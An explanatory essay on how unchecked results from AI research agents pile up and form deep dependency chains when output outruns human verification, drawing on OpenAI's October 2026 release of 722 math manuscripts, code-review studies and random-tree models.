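# Unchecked results in automated research: how they accumulate when output outruns verification

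## What is an unchecked result that others build on?

In automated research, AI agents (programs built on large language models) choose the steps of a task, run code or experiments and write up what they find, while people set the goals and read some of the output. Scientists have always used one another's findings without redoing them. A chemist who looks up a boiling point rarely measures it again, which is sensible because somebody has usually checked the figure already. This practice is less safe with AI agents' findings, because agents can produce them much faster than people can check them, and another agent can use a finding minutes after it appears. Later work then depends on claims that nobody has verified.

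A result here is any claim, proof, measurement or piece of code that later work can build on. Results and their uses form a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for each result and an arrow from each result to whatever relies on it.

Suppose an AI agent measures the boiling point of a new solvent with a miscalibrated thermometer and gets 82 °C, when the true value is 91 °C. A second agent designs a distillation column around 82 °C, and a third estimates what the column will cost to run. Even if the design and the estimate contain no mistakes in reasoning, both are unsound because they depend on a wrong measurement. This is an inherited error, and checking the arithmetic in the cost estimate will not reveal it.

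How much damage an inherited error does depends on the field. A column with generous tolerances might still work at 91 °C. Errors do the most damage in mathematics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI points out that one mistake in a proof's chain of reasoning destroys the whole argument. The same is true when the chain runs through several papers.

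### Two kinds of check

A step check establishes that a result follows from its premises, which the checker takes as given. For example, a checker might go through the cost estimate line by line while accepting the column design.

An end-to-end check establishes whether the result itself holds, whatever its premises. Example: building the column and reading the electricity meter.

A step check can find an error made in that step, but not one inherited from an earlier result. An end-to-end check can expose both kinds, though it doesn't show which of the three agents made the error, and it usually takes more work. Sometimes no end-to-end check is available. A theorem, for example, can't be checked by measurement, and the nearest equivalent is a second proof from different premises.

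Much of the checking done in science falls short of either. A peer reviewer reads the argument and judges whether it is coherent, but takes the data, the code and most of the cited work on trust, so peer review is only a partial step check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a November commentary on research that people and AI systems do together, argues that reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or recover every source. Checking that the authors skipped passes to people with less time and context. Having a language model do the reviewers' reading does not help much, because agreement among models that share sources, methods or earlier outputs is not independent evidence.

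A passing test shows that code gave the expected answer on the inputs somebody thought to try. If the same agent wrote the cost model and the test, and assumed 82 °C in both, the test passes even if that temperature is wrong.

Reproducing a number usually means running the same code on the same data, or using the same instrument on the same sample. A match rules out typing errors, lost files and made-up numbers, but the faulty thermometer will read 82 °C tomorrow as well, still nine degrees off. Replication uses another thermometer and a fresh sample, so it checks the result from end to end. People often use the two words interchangeably.

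### When the debt begins

An unchecked result does little harm if nobody uses it. A wrong boiling point can sit in a notebook for years, but it causes problems when someone orders a distillation column based on it.

Celik and Al-Hashimi build their account of verification debt on this point. Verification debt is the checking still to be done on results that later work already relies on. It begins when somebody plans an experiment around an idea, interprets data in its light or derives a further claim from it before anyone has examined it properly. Each further step that depends on the idea increases the damage an error would do and makes the original grounds harder to reconstruct. They argue that a speculative idea can stay unverified without creating debt as long as everyone can see that it is provisional and nobody treats it as evidence.

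Reliance can include decisions as well as claims. A mathematician who drops a problem after hearing that an AI system has solved it has relied on that result, but a dependency graph built from citations would miss this because she never cites it.

The two authors admit that the metaphor has limits. Research never puts every proposition beyond doubt, and trying to verify everything would halt it, so the goal can't be zero debt. They instead propose decision gates, points at which the next stage of work depends on particular claims. At each gate, an accountable person either clears the outstanding checks or openly accepts the risk of going on without them. They also stress that debt does not imply falsehood. They don't discuss one weakness in the comparison with money, which is that a borrower knows the size of the loan, but someone who skips a check can't know how much it matters until they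 do it. The check may take an afternoon and confirm everything, or it may invalidate a year of research.

The framework is a set of propositions that its authors say still need testing. One indicator they suggest for measuring the debt is the dependency depth of unchecked claims. A related measure is a result's unchecked depth, the number of consecutive unchecked results directly beneath it. If nobody checks anything in the solvent example, the measurement has an unchecked depth of zero, the column design one and the cost estimate two. An end-to-end check of the design would bring the cost estimate's unchecked depth back to zero. A step check would help much less because it would leave the wrong boiling point in place.

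Depth also requires that the dependencies between claims never form a loop, because a loop has no first claim to count from. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe this ring pattern, in which claims inform one another in turn, and warn that circular reasoning of this kind corroborates nothing.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, written by an unreleased internal AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a principal result, companion arguments, consequences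 and alternative proofs. Parts of the collection therefore depended on other parts from the day it came out.

OpenAI also supplied formalisations of many proofs, in which the statement and its proof are rewritten in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from the repository.

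OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to the repository's history file, where OpenAI attributed all three withdrawals to a single sign error, a plus where a minus belonged or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction used by two others that depended on it.

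These theorems follow the same pattern as the solvent example. The manuscript with the wrong sign had an error of its own. The two dependent manuscripts inherited that error, and nothing in OpenAI's account points to a further mistake in their own reasoning. If the flawed manuscript rested only on established mathematics, its unchecked depth was zero and that of the two dependents was at least one. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. A referee who carefully checked each step of either dependent manuscript, but accepted the construction it borrowed, could have passed it. The withdrawn theorems may well be true, but at the moment nothing supports them.

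One of the three manuscripts, on a question in algebraic geometry about Weil classes on "split abelian eightfolds", is in a folder dated 18 September 2026. If the model finished it that day, OpenAI withdrew it about nineteen days later. The checking lag is the time between producing a result and checking it, and the cycle time is the time between a result and the next result built on it. For the sign error, the cycle time was shorter than the checking lag, because the dependent manuscripts already existed when the error was found. When that happens, a correction comes too late to keep the error out of the later results, and they have to be fixed afterward.

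Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. According to Infobae, Scientific American reported that experts had detected it. Both could be true. If the internal audit did find the error, OpenAI was able to catch it but did so after publication.

OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts at the same time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. The clearer dependencies matter because readers can't trace an inherited error if a manuscript doesn't state which results it relies on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread across several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have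 announced the Lean-verified ones first.

Corrections continued after that first day. Infobae reports that three manuscripts had been withdrawn by late November. It also cites an article in The Conversation saying that OpenAI had corrected others for faults that invalidated their conclusions. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. This is good practice and helps readers who check for updates, but it is less help to someone who built on the 6 October version and didn't check again.

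### Five quantities

Putting numbers on a case like this takes five quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R | output rate | new results per month |
| V | checking capacity | results that people and programs can properly check per month |
| c | checked share | V divided by R: the fraction of results that get a check before other work builds on them |
| U | unchecked stock | results that exist and that nobody has yet checked |
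| e | error rate per step | the probability that a result is wrongly derived even if everything it rests on is right |

The formula for c assumes that checkers take new results first and reach them before anyone else builds on them. If V is larger than R, c is 1. Verification debt includes only the unchecked results that something already relies on, whereas U counts all of them.

The OpenAI release gives a rough idea of the sizes involved, though the arithmetic here is an illustration, not a published estimate. If each manuscript counts as one result and the whole release is assigned to October, R for that month is 722 from a single model. If each of the 372 families has exactly one main result, and a Lean proof counts as a proper check, then c is 0.42 for the main results. About 156 of them are checked and the other 216 go into U, not counting the 350 companion manuscripts.

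Both suppositions are sometimes too generous. A Lean proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the prose beside it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge-led study that found such a mismatch, though probably not a fatal one, in OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. The share is also a little uncertain. According to Fakti.bg, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had been released without full verification, which fits only loosely with 42%.

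V is much harder to estimate, and the available evidence comes from individual mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his speciality, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, and he expects acceptance by the community to take time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. These reactions, which Infobae collected from other outlets, suggest that human checking was slow but don't give a rate.

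To estimate e, we need the number of manuscripts that someone actually checked in those first days and the number of those with errors of their own, including any behind the fourteen revisions. Dividing the three withdrawals by all 722 manuscripts gives 0.4%, but that treats every unexamined manuscript as correct. It also counts two withdrawals caused by inherited errors, while e counts only a result's own errors, so only the sign error belongs in the count. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is worried about the more than half of the proofs that have no Lean verification.

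How fast does the unchecked stock U grow when R exceeds V? Better agents should make fewer mistakes per step, which lowers e, but faster agents also stack more unchecked results on top of one another before any check arrives. Does the lower error rate make up for the deeper chains?

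## How fast does the stock of unchecked results grow?

If a field produces R results a month and checks V, its stock of unchecked results changes by R minus V each month. If V is larger than R, the stock shrinks until nothing is left to check.

Suppose a research group produces 100 results a month and checks 80. (The numbers in this example and its variations are illustrative.) The stock of unchecked results grows by 20 a month, so after a year 240 of the group's 1,200 results are unchecked. The group then hands its work to AI agents and produces 1,000 results a month, but its members still check only 80, so the stock grows by 920 a month.

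| | 100 results a month | 1,000 results a month |
|---|---|---|
| Results after a year | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Checks after a year | 960 | 960 |
| Unchecked stock (U) | 240 | 11,040 |
| Unchecked share | 20% | 92% |
| Months needed to clear the stock | 3 | 138 |

When output rises tenfold, the stock of unchecked results grows 46 times as fast, because the group has time to check 80 of the first 100 results and none of the extra 900. In general, multiplying output by k multiplies the growth of the stock by (k − c)/(1 − c), where c is the share of results checked before the increase. Here that is (10 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 46. The multiplier is much larger if the group was close to keeping up. The same tenfold increase would make the stock grow 19 times as fast if the group had been checking half its results, and 451 times as fast if it had been checking 98% of them.

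The 138 months in the last row assume that the agents stop producing results. If they continue at the same rate, the group never catches up. The same row also shows how long a result from the end of the year waits if the group checks its oldest results first, which is three months at the lower output and eleven and a half years at the higher one. Checking the newest results first shortens the wait for the 80 results it checks each month, but the group may never get to the others.

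### Output that keeps growing

Output may keep growing, since agents keep getting faster and cheaper. Suppose it starts at 100 results a month and grows smoothly, doubling every six months, while the group still checks 80 a month. Over the first t months, the group produces 100 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1) results.

| After | Results produced | Results checked | Unchecked stock | Unchecked share |
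|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,600 | 960 | 1,640 | 63% |
| 2 years | 12,980 | 1,920 | 11,060 | 85% |
| 3 years | 54,530 | 2,880 | 51,650 | 95% |

After two years, the group has about as many unchecked results as the group that went straight to 1,000 a month had after one year. From then on, the 80 checks hardly affect the total, which doubles about every six months, as output does.

If the group hires enough checkers to double its checks every year, it carries out about 9,700 checks in three years instead of 2,880. It still has about 44,800 unchecked results at the end, only 13% fewer than if the rate of checking had stayed constant. The ratio of V to R depends on the difference between the two growth rates. With output doubling every six months and checks every twelve, the ratio halves every year. The unchecked share stays at 20% only if checks also double every six months, and even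 then the stock reaches about 10,900 after three years.

### Stock, share and debt

A group that produces 1,000 results a month and checks 800 leaves a fifth of them unchecked, as does a group that produces 100 and checks 80. But after a year the first group has 2,400 unchecked results and the second has 240. The unchecked share is the probability that a randomly chosen result is unchecked. It depends on the ratio of V to R, so it stays the same if both rates are constant. The stock determines how much work catching up would take, and it grows every month by the difference between R and V.

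Verification debt is only part of that stock. Suppose other work builds on three in ten results, or 300 of the 1,000 produced each month. If checkers pick at random, they check 8% of those 300, and the other 276 support other work unchecked. If checkers knew in advance which results people would use, they could use all 80 checks on those, which would leave 220 unchecked.

At 100 results a month, the same foresight removes the debt, because others will use only 30 of the results and the group can check 80. Choosing well which results to check can eliminate the debt only when the fraction that others use is no larger than V divided by R. As output grows, fewer fields meet that condition. It is also hard to predict which results others will use.

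The model assumes that every check takes the same amount of time, though checking one proof can take an afternoon and checking another can take a year. It keeps a result in the stock until someone checks it, even if everyone has forgotten it. It also assumes that V doesn't depend on R, but the people who check results may also supervise the agents. If supervision took half their checking time, V would drop to 40. That would triple the small group's stock, from 240 to 720, but add only about 4% to the stock of the group with 1,000 results a month, because that group checked very few of its results to begin with.

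### Why checking can fall behind

The two-rate model takes V as given, so it doesn't explain why anyone would let checking fall so far behind. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer an economic explanation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of carrying out a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the outcome depends on scarce expert time.

The model covers a whole economy, with tasks ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Firms give a task to an AI agent when the agent costs less than a person's wage. Somebody checks the outcome only if the check costs less than the budget for it. The cost of a check is the expert's wage, multiplied by how long a mistake takes to show up, and divided by the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler can reject faulty code in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to fail.

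For example, if the wage is 100, the delay is 2 and experience is 4, in arbitrary units, the check costs 50, and a firm with a budget of 60 runs it. If experience falls to 3, the check costs about 67 and the firm skips it. The agent still does the task, because that decision doesn't depend on the cost of the check.

Catalini and colleagues use "verifiable share" for the part of agents' work that people have the resources to check. It corresponds roughly to c in the two-rate model. They call the rest "latent debt". Despite its name, latent debt is closer to the monthly growth of U than to verification debt, because it includes unchecked work that nobody relies on.

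V might also shrink, because people become experts partly by doing routine work, and agents take over that work first. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that total falls to a third, experience eventually does too, and every check takes three times as long.

The paper's other main claim is that skipping a check can be rational for whoever skips it. Suppose a check costs a lab $500 and would prevent an expected loss of $5,000, but 95% of that loss would fall on other people who rely on the result. The check would save the lab only $250, so the lab skips it, even though it would save everyone together ten times its price. The argument seems to carry over well to research, where many of the people harmed by a mistake are strangers who read the lab's work later, though reputation gives the lab some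 reason to care about them.

This supports a fixed V less than it might seem to. In the paper's formula, each firm adds checking until a little more would cost as much as the harm it would spare that firm. The harm grows with the amount of agent labour, so if firms bear any of it and extra checking stays as effective as before, they check more as output rises. The formula predicts that firms will check too little, but not that the amount of checking will stay the same.

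The paper's conclusions about the verifiable share have a similar gap. In the core model, as computing power grows without limit, this share approaches the fraction of tasks that people can afford to check, which stays above zero as long as enough expertise survives. But the paper later claims that the volume of agents' work forces the share to zero. That would require either expertise to collapse or checkers to run out of hours, and the formula for the share puts no limit on hours.

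Part of the scarcity also comes from how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program runs a test on some code, it counts as execution instead. Verification therefore includes only what machines can't do. In the two-rate model, by contrast, a successful proof check adds to V. The core model also isn't fitted to any data, so it can explain why checking might lag but not by how much.

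### A projected gap of 250 to 30,000 times

Mo (2026) projects that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of 2^8 to 2^15, or roughly 250 to 30,000, within five years. The projection appears in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The calculation starts from the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. Mo reports that this length doubled about every seven months, and about every four months in 2024–2025. Over five years, that gives between eight and nine doublings at the slower pace and fifteen at the faster one. Mo assumes that human checking capacity stays constant and treats the growth in task length as growth in the gap between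 output and verification.

If output grew as fast as task length, the group in the running example would go from 100 results a month to between 25,600 and about 3.3 million, while checks stayed at 80. But an agent that can handle a forty-hour task instead of a twenty-hour one doesn't produce twice as many results, because it may take longer and produce one larger result. The number of results depends on how many agents people run, what each run costs and how many runs succeed, and METR's measure covers none of these.

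Mo's projection could perhaps be defended instead by comparing hours of work produced with hours of checking available. If a result that represents twice as much work takes twice as long to check, then V, counted in results per month, halves each time task length doubles. The ratio of R to V would then grow as Mo projects even if the number of results stayed the same.

That holds only where checking takes a fixed fraction of the time the original work took, and the relationship between the two varies a lot between fields. Catalini and colleagues point to protein structures and mathematical proofs, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. But if a drug's side effects appear after ten years, the wait doesn't depend on how long the agent worked.

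Holding checking constant is also a modeling choice. Mo describes the projection as a simple extrapolation and adds that the asymmetry would be stark even if progress slowed considerably. That direction seems right, but the factor of 30,000 is better read as a projection of how long agents can work unaided than as a forecast of U.

### Code review at one software company

The best measurements of both rates come from software. Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, and a colleague usually reviews each one before it becomes part of the product. Code that others build on is a result, so a pull request is a fairly good unit for R, and a review is a possible unit for V.

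*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached that level in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI tools and kept rising as the developer used them more. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They are less sure of the size of the increase than of its direction, because the tools were not assigned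 at random.

The company's total output grew 3.1 times and output per developer grew 2.1 times, so the number of active developers grew about 1.5 times. The number of people who reviewed code also grew 1.5 times. Reviewers therefore kept up with the growth in staff, but the load on each one doubled, almost entirely because each developer produced more.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
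| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much unreviewed work grew. If the company went from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100, and the study's shares and totals start from the same baseline, then the number without human review rose from about 110 a month to about 990. That is nine times as many from about three times the output. The running example shows the same effect at a larger scale.

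V did rise in the same calculation, from 890 to about 2,110 pull requests with some human review. But much of the increase came from approvals without comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If only reviews with a written comment count as proper checks, V rose from 390 to about 650, mostly because there were more reviewers.

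The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is evidence that skipped reviews do less damage than one might fear, at least over a few months. But it only covers mistakes that somebody noticed, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

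The company is also an unusually favourable case for output growth because it put no limit on spending for AI tools. The average developer's monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. At that rate, doubling output every six months would require steep increases in spending.

The case also provides a rough test of Mo's projection. At Mo's doubling times, the length of tasks that agents can handle would have grown by a factor of about four to ten between early 2025 and April 2026. The company's output per developer, counted in pull requests, doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the count misses some of the growth. Still, output at this firm grew more slowly than task length.

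### Code review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, also found an increase in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. This code is closer to research than a software company's products are. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code (183% more) in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024.

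Reviewers appeared to keep pace. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI traces was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally.

Human comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without AI traces and to 36% for those with them. If the amount of code nearly tripled while the comment rate fell this much, reviewers were writing about as many comments per contributor as before, or perhaps up to 30% more. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an average, and because the comment rate covers only code that somebody reviewed. But it suggests that human attention stayed nearly constant while the amount of code to review almost tripled.

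Reviewers may have commented less because they checked less carefully, but they may also have found less to criticise or left the small points to automated tools. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive. Comment rates also fell for code with no trace of AI use. Some of that code may have come from AI anyway, or all the code may compete for the same reviewers. If it does, a large increase in AI output lowers the checked share of everyone's results, including those that people produce by hand.

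Human review was least common for the accounts that automated most heavily. The study identifies 42 accounts that used automated tools to merge at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes in the full set of projects, and about 40% in projects that were active throughout. The share was about 50% in early 2024.

Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), reports that most pull requests people write with AI close without explicit review. It also found that developers with little stake in a project got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One possible reason is that these changes are easy, in which case a light check may be enough. But the evidence on whether reviewers check AI-written code less strictly is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written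 pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Much less is public about the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also note that none of these companies publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. Outsiders therefore have some idea of R at these companies but almost no information about V.

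### Papers

Comparable measurements for scientific papers are harder to find. Mo argues that major machine-learning conferences already receive tens of thousands of submissions and that the number of qualified reviewers can't grow at the same pace, but gives no count of reviewers. The argument is at least plausible. Conferences draw their reviewers from the same community that writes the papers, so the number of reviewers tends to grow with the number of authors, and more authors alone would not raise the load per reviewer. But if AI lets each author write twice as many papers, that load doubles, as it did at the software company.

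Systems that write whole papers can raise R without adding authors. Mo mentions the AI Scientist, from the company Sakana, whose work passed peer review for a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. OpenAI's October release gives a better sense of speed, with an average of roughly three hours of computing per result. At that rate, one process running without a break would produce eight results a day, or 240 a month, which is three times what the group in the running example can check. The true rate is probably lower, since the average may leave out computing spent on problems the model failed to solve.

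Such a release cannot rely on much human checking. Mathematicians like Kevin Buzzard, who went through some of the manuscripts, have no obligation to check any of them. A journal assigns referees to the papers it receives, but a repository has none, so V for its contents depends on who is interested enough to check them.

The backlog can be worse in laboratory science. Mo describes a hypothetical biology lab where an AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a compound. If 1% of the suggestions reflect quirks in the data rather than real biology, 100 of them are worthless, and nobody knows which. At 80 tests a month, the lab would need more than ten years to find them all.

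### Does checking have to stay constant?

Before agents, the time analysts needed for each analysis limited how much reviewers had to check. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents have removed this limit and can now produce publishable claims faster than science can verify them. They also argue that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute one just as easily, which is a reason not to treat V as fixed.

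One demonstration of the problem used data from a US health survey. One agent had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and another had to find no such link. Both were limited to defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D in the blood, with a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. The second reported an effect of almost exactly zero.

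The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per unit. Converted to 10 units, its margin of error runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, a range that includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to contradict the first, and the more modest conclusion is that any link is tiny. Even so, the experiment shows how easily agents can add to R. Each analysis could have become a paper, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the other existed.

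Fa and Culjak want agents to try to refute every claim before anyone publishes it. They point to POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines the results while limiting false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs in a comparison and took much less time. But POPPER works on existing data and can't run physical experiments. In one case its developers analysed, it concluded that a gene had a regulatory effect in a type of white blood cell, but that effect may not exist.

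Part of V can therefore grow with computing power, including when a program checks a formal proof, but part of it can't. Suppose the agents in the group with 1,000 results a month try to refute every result and discard 700 each month. The group then checks 80 of the remaining 300 by experiment, and the other 220 join the stock. After a year the stock holds 2,640 unchecked results instead of 11,040. It still grows every month, but about four times more slowly.

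That calculation assumes that the agents discard the right 700. If they reject sound results along with weak ones, the stock shrinks but discoveries are lost, and nobody will notice the loss. If they share the blind spots of the agents that produced the results, the worst mistakes are among the 300 that remain. Fa and Culjak recommend labeling agents' findings that rest only on existing data as hypotheses, not conclusions, until an experiment confirms them. The label doesn't reduce the stock, but it can keep verification debt down if later researchers respect it.

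## How deep do chains of unchecked results become?

After a year at 1,000 results a month, the faster group in the running example has produced 12,000 results and checked 960 of them, leaving 11,040 unchecked. For the same number of unchecked results, the harm a mistake in one of them can do depends on how the results build on one another. A mistake in the 500th result affects no others if every result builds directly on the first, but it can affect the next 11,500 if each result builds on the one before it.

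Depth is the number of links between a result and the start of its chain. The calculations about this group use assumed numbers for illustration, while the theorems and measured graphs come from published work.

### Ten times the output, two more links

Suppose each new result builds on exactly one earlier result, chosen at random with equal probability. Mathematicians call this a random recursive tree. A new result lies one link deeper than the result it builds on, so its expected depth is one plus the average depth of everything before it. The second result has depth 1, the third has 1 + 1/2 on average, the fourth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and so on. For the nth result, the sum is close to the natural logarithm of n (ln n) plus 0.58.

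Chains deepen slowly when each new result builds on a randomly chosen earlier one, because the earlier result is usually far back in the sequence. The 12,000th result builds on one that is, on average, near the 6,000th, and the chain reaches the first result after about ten steps.

| | 1,200 results | 12,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth, random choice | 7 | 9 |
| Greatest depth, random choice | about 19 | about 26 |
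| Greatest depth, always building on the newest | 1,199 | 11,999 |

*A random walk among random graphs* (2024) gives the theorem behind the top row. As n grows, the depth of the nth result divided by ln n approaches one, and the variation around ln n follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the square root of ln n, or about three links for 12,000 results. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Atypical Decay Rates for Atypical Heights in Random Recursive Trees*, credit Pittel with a 1994 theorem that puts the deepest result about 2.718 × ln n links from the start. Pittel's formula is exact only as n approaches infinity and probably overstates the depth of trees this small.

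People and agents usually prefer to build on recent work rather than choosing at random. *Depth properties of scaled attachment random recursive trees* (2012) covers rules in which the position of the chosen result is a random fraction X of the position of the new one. Depth is then about ln n divided by μ, where μ is the average of −ln X. An even choice among all earlier results gives μ = 1, so ten times as many results add about 2.3 links. If every result builds on one chosen evenly from the newest 10%, μ is about 0.052, and ten times as many results add about 44 links.

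Even then, depth grows only with the logarithm of output. It grows in proportion to output if agents build on a fixed number of recent results as the field grows. For example, agents that always build on one of the ten newest results move back 5.5 positions per link on average, so the chain beneath the 12,000th result has about 2,200 links.

If each result builds on the newest one, depth is the elapsed time divided by the cycle time. A line of work with a one-year cycle gets one link deeper each year, and a line with a two-day cycle gets about 180 links deeper. At that pace, the group needs about 66 lines running side by side to produce its 12,000 results. Running ten times as many lines would multiply output by ten but leave the depth at 180. Agents that worked ten times as fast would also multiply output by ten, but they would raise the depth to 1,800. To judge how a tenfold rise in output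 affects depth, one therefore needs to know whether it comes from more agents or from faster ones.

### How long is the unchecked run beneath a result?

Suppose each result in a chain gets an end-to-end check with probability c, independently of the others. The result directly beneath a new one is unchecked with probability 1 − c, the first two beneath it are both unchecked with probability (1 − c)², and so on. In a long lineage, the sum of these terms approaches (1 − c)/c, which is the average unchecked depth, or the average number of consecutive unchecked results directly beneath a new one.

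For the group with 100 results a month, c is 0.8 and the average run is 0.25 results. For the group with 1,000, c is 0.08 and the average run is 11.5. Run lengths in the second group vary a lot, and about one result in five has 20 or more unchecked results directly beneath it.

The run is 46 times as long at the higher output, and the unchecked stock also grew 46 times as fast. The ratios match because c is V/R, so the formula (1 − c)/c equals (R − V)/V, the number of unchecked results the group adds for each check it carries out.

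A run can't be longer than the chain that contains it. In the random tree, a typical result among the 12,000 has nine others beneath it, so the sum stops after nine terms and comes to about 6 instead of 11.5. If the group checked nothing, the typical run would be 9. This limit has almost no effect at c = 0.8, where runs are short anyway, or in a fast line of 180 links, which is much longer than a typical run.

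With step checks, which miss inherited errors, 92% of the steps in a new result's lineage are unchecked and can still make it wrong. In a chain of 180 steps, that is about 166.

The formula also assumes that checkers choose results at random. Suppose the group instead uses its 960 checks on the oldest results first, as someone working through a backlog might. By the end of the year it has checked nothing produced after the first month, and a new result in a two-day line has about 168 unchecked results directly beneath it. The same number of checks gives an average of 11.5 if they are made at random, and a little under 6 if they are made at regular intervals along each line. Checking at regular intervals requires a reliable record of dependencies to show which results belong to which line.

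### When every result gets its check, but late

We can also derive unchecked depth from the checking lag. Suppose each result builds on the newest one and gets a proper check a fixed time after it appears. The unchecked part of the chain is then the results produced during the lag, so its depth is the lag divided by the cycle time.

| Cycle time | Unchecked results in the chain, with a six-month lag |
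|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 |
| One month | 6 |
| One week | 26 |
| Two days | 91 |
| Three hours | 1,460 |

With a one-year cycle and a six-month lag, the newest result is unchecked for half of each year, and nothing builds on it during those months. The average over time is therefore half an unchecked result.

The results in the lower rows are worse. This group has enough checkers to match its output, so V divided by R is 1 and its unchecked stock doesn't grow. But if its cycle takes two days, it still builds about 90 links deep on unchecked work. The definition of c assumes that checkers reach each result before anyone uses it, which isn't true here. To keep the run at half a link with a two-day cycle, the group would need to finish each check within a day.

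Results in OpenAI's October release took an average of three hours each. At that pace, a chain of about 150 results could have formed in the roughly nineteen days that apparently passed before OpenAI withdrew one of the sign-error manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew only two dependent manuscripts. Dividing the lag by the cycle time gives the maximum length of a chain, which a line of work reaches only if every new result builds on the last one, and the model seems to have worked mostly on separate problems.

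### Results with several parents

Most results rest on more than one earlier result. The distillation column depends on the solvent's boiling point, the strength of the steel and the simulation software. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes separate measures for depth, the longest chain of prerequisites beneath a result, and bulk, the number of distinct links among everything beneath it. Bulk counts a shared part once, however many branches use it. The number of ancestors, or all the results beneath a given one, is similar to bulk and easier to estimate.

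*The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph* (Janson, 2023) studies a model in which each new result builds on d earlier ones chosen at random, and examines how many results are ancestors of the newest, meaning that tracing back from it leads to them. A rough argument gives the answer when d = 2. Tracing back from result n, each ancestor uses up one untraced link and adds two, so by position k there are roughly n/k untraced links. Links begin to lead to the same results once there are as many links as earlier results left, which happens around the square root of n. Nearly every result older than that is an ancestor.

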